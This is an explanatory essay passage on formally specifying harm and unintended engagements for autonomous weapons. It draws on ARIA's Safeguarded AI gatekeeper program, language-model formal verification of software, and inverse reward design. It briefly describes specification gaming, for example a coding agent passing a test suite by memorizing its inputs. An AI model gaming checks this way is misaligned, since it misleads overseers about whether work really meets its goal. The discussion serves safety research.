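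Suppose a strike puts a man from a besieged town in the hospital. His utility is 0.4 after the strike and would have been 0.7 if the weapon had not fired, so the second condition is met. The definition counts the strike as harm if the default is 0.8, the level of an ordinary life in peacetime, but not if it is 0.3, which is about what people in the town can expect. The definition is precise in both cases, but whoever sets the default decides whether the strike counts as harm. The definition also counts a lawful attack on an enemy soldier as harm unless someone adds an exception.

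In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann suggests a different baseline: what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A tester can calculate this by running the same simulation without the shot. But a strike might kill two villagers while stopping an attack that would have killed five others. Total deaths would be lower than if the weapon had done nothing, yet two people would be dead who would otherwise have lived. The specification therefore has to state whether harm is counted in total or person by person.

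"Intended" is even harder to specify. The proposal allows specifications to use neural networks for concepts that nobody can define by hand, or to refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. A developer could therefore train a network to predict which targets a commander would want attacked, and prove that the weapon never fires without the network's approval. If the network approves an abandoned tank with children playing on it, the weapon can destroy the tank and the proof will still be correct. Dalrymple and his co-authors cite Goodhart's law and warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a strong optimizer is working against it.

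They also point out that engineers can sometimes specify the behavior of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, a car's designers can require it to keep a safe distance from other vehicles without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. This works because distance does not depend on how the car classifies what it detects. The approach helps less with unintended engagements, because the requirement for the whole weapon already contains the word that is hard to define, "unintended".

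### The UK program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the idea into practice since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program designed by David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The original plan was to show that AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

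The program has since changed direction. Dalrymple canceled a plan to fund a team that would train specialized AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

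Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the new plan, published in May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper also gives little protection if people can get the same AI without one, and ARIA says events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

None of these reasons is that specifications proved too hard to write, so the change of direction is not evidence against the idea. But cybersecurity has some of the clearest specifications. It also has a military precedent in an earlier DARPA program, where software with machine-checked proofs withstood prolonged attacks by professional hackers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs covered whether an intruder could take over the aircraft's software, not whether its crew or computer would choose the right target.

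Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on specifications as AI produces and checks proofs in bulk. She writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine both carefully. The program is studying how groups with different views could agree on acceptable risks. An older version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams for this kind of work, with backgrounds that include economics, law and philosophy.

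### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs.

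Fuzzing is the software industry's version of falsification. A program feeds huge numbers of inputs to the code and watches for crashes. Each library in OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs for this purpose. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, which Claude then tried to prove. For a test program p, the specification was roughly

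for every input i smaller than 64 MB, run(p, i) ends normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 test programs. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

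All three parts of the guaranteed-safe proposal are present. The world model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification is the rule about ending normally, and the verifier is the proof checker Rocq. The guarantee has the usual limits, so it does not cover a 70 MB file or the same library on a different kind of chip. On October 30, Leip (2026) published a proof for a complete program on x86, a far more common type of processor, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Even a correct proof about a chip's instructions does not cover the chip's physics. Dalrymple and his co-authors note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

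Memory errors suit formal definition unusually well. A program has permission to use certain parts of the computer's memory, and an error occurs when it reads or writes somewhere else:

G ( access(a) → a is in allocated memory )

Here a is an address, which is a number, and the computer's own state determines which addresses are allocated at each moment. The formula doesn't depend on what the program is for. It works for both a web browser and a missile's guidance software, so one definition served all 123 libraries. The closest term in weapons policy is leaving an assigned zone.

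Other bugs can be recognized only by knowing what the program is for. A banking program that pays the same bill twice uses only its own memory and doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. An unintended engagement resembles a logic bug more than a memory error, because every component of the weapon may be working when it happens.

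A proof can show that a program does what it is meant to do if someone has already written that purpose down exactly. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case. It takes one line to state, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude needed 13 million lines and 11 days to prove it in a form that a computer could check. The length of a proof has little to do with how hard it is to state what should be proved.

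Proofs make one kind of specification gaming much harder. A coding agent can pass a test suite by memorizing its inputs, but a proof has to hold for every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The remaining risk is in the specification. A program that quits as soon as it starts satisfies a rule against memory errors, just as a weapon that never fires satisfies a rule against attacking the wrong person. Working with existing libraries limited this risk for the researchers, but an agent writing new code to satisfy the memory rule would also need a rule about what the code must do.

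### Specification as the bottleneck

A decade before these results, Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, called specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Kristin Rozier, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, had helped analyze an automated air traffic control system. Her team spent more than 100 person-hours writing the specifications and a model of the system, which the computer checked in less than ten hours. A later study of a more complex version took more than 1,000 person-hours to prepare, and its 1,620 checks took about 135 hours in all.

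Instant proofs would have saved Rozier's team computer time but no preparation. Her projects used model checking, in which a computer automatically searches a simplified model, so proving already took little work. For complete programs such as seL4, proof had been a bottleneck. Language models have now largely removed it, so her argument applies to more software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*, writing that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Rozier's figures support it.

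Specifications are scarce partly because engineers often don't write any until late. Rozier reports that some critical systems at NASA never had formal requirements, and that others got them only in the testing phase. Where written rules exist, they are usually meant for people. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to verify that an uncrewed aircraft follows Britain's Rules of the Air. The rules have about 15,000 words, and the researchers formalized three short passages. One requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right when there is "danger of collision", a phrase that someone must first turn into numbers. Other aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and Sogokon and colleagues say nobody can yet formalize these.

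Rozier lists several automatic checks for the quality of a specification. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Check | What it finds | Example for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Rules that no run could ever meet | "Never fire" together with "destroy two targets" |
| Vacuity | A condition that never arises | A rule for lost communications in a simulator whose radio never fails |
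| Realizability | Rules that no system can guarantee in every situation | "Hit every target" when some targets can hide |
| Coverage | Behavior that no rule concerns | No rule about where a missile goes after an abort |

These checks are worth running because they don't require anyone to judge what the rules are for. For the same reason, they can't detect when a consistent and complete set of rules permits the wrong attacks.

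AI may also make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest that it could propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates give different results. An officer who can't define an unintended engagement may still be able to say which of two definitions classifies a particular strike correctly.

### Inverse reward design

A specification that may be wrong can still be evidence of what its author wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have a robot treat its reward function this way. They assume the designer chose a reward that leads to good behavior in the situations she had in mind. In other situations, the robot should consider every reward that would have worked equally well in the ones she had in mind.

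In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains it on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and never thinks of lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive straight through lava.

The method writes a reward as a set of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M her training maps, and φ̃ the average amount of each feature that the robot meets on M when it follows w̃. If her true weights were w, the probability that she would write w̃ is proportional to

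exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behavior is by her true standard, and β is how competent the robot assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

P(w given w̃ and M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. It keeps the robot from favoring weights that just give every route a high score.

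The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the formula and doesn't affect the result. If its value was independent of the other weights beforehand, the robot still has no useful information about it afterwards. A literal reading of Alice's reward would instead set the weight to zero.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route has four steps including one on lava, and a detour has seven. The lava weight could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. (These numbers are invented.)

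| How the robot scores a route | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward, taken literally | −4 | −7 | Lava |
| Average over the three weights | −4 | −7 | Lava |
| Worst of the three weights | −14 | −7 | Detour |

Averaging throws the uncertainty away, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst plausible weight.

They tested the method on simulated maps with 5 percent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no indicator for lava and got only 50 numbers from its sensors for each square. It still did about as well when the reward was based directly on those numbers, but much worse when the reward was based on the labels of a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The method then had to infer the reward from behavior planned on those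 labels, which made it harder to discover how uncertain the reward was. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse with these labels, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. A weapon that takes its classifier's labels literally would have the same problem. If the classifier labels an ambulance as an army truck, nothing looks unfamiliar, so the weapon has no reason to be cautious.

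### A failure definition written for the desert

Inverse reward design can be adapted to a failure definition. Suppose a tester writes a definition for a desert war, where every tracked vehicle is an enemy tank and every other vehicle on the road is civilian and unarmed. She defines a failure as a strike on anything without tracks. A definition based on guns would have led to the same behavior in the desert, so her wording is not evidence for one definition over the other. The army then sends the weapon to a farming valley.

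| Object in the valley | Failure if "no tracks" | Failure if "no gun" | Cautious weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | No | No | May fire |
| Excavator on tracks | No | Yes | Holds fire |
| Pickup with a machine gun | Yes | No | Holds fire |
| Family car | Yes | Yes | Holds fire |

Read literally, the desert definition allows the weapon to destroy the excavator, so no falsifier that uses that definition will report the strike. A tester who keeps both definitions can have the oracle return a third result, "disputed", whenever the two give different results. A human panel would then need to judge only the disputed runs.

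She can do this only if she has kept the desert scenarios as well as the definition, because the inference depends on both. Hawley had to ask a contractor's engineer where Patriot's automatic rules came from, but a weapon's test file could routinely include the origin of each rule.

### What the method costs

The cautious weapon also spares the pickup with the machine gun, which may be about to fire on soldiers. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. In a city where nearly everything is new, the weapon might never fire. An enemy who understood this could protect his tanks by making them look unfamiliar.

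The robot can also consider only the rewards that its designers listed. Neither definition in the valley mentions who is near the target, so both would permit a strike on a tank with children on it, and the oracle would not mark the case as disputed. Adding more candidate definitions helps, but someone has to think of them. The method also assumes that designers make random errors, whereas a program office that always leans toward lenient definitions makes a systematic error.

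A less obvious difficulty with worst-case planning is that the result depends on the baseline the robot compares each action with. If holding fire counts as zero, the weapon fires only when every candidate definition favors firing, but if firing counts as zero, it fires unless every candidate favors holding. This seemingly minor choice reverses the burden of proof, even though the rewards are the same in both cases. Holding fire is the natural baseline for most weapons, but it may not be for a ship's last defense against missiles.

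Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by asking the designer to choose among possible rewards, and each choice reveals more about what she wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, treating each as an observation of the same true reward. This approach reduced the burden on designers and improved overall performance.

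For weapons, one officer could define failure for the desert and another for the valley. The second would see the excavator and probably wouldn't write a rule about tracks, so the combined evidence would favor the rule about guns. Neither officer would have learned about a port full of civilian ships with armed guards, so a weapon sent there would again have to hold its fire or ask.
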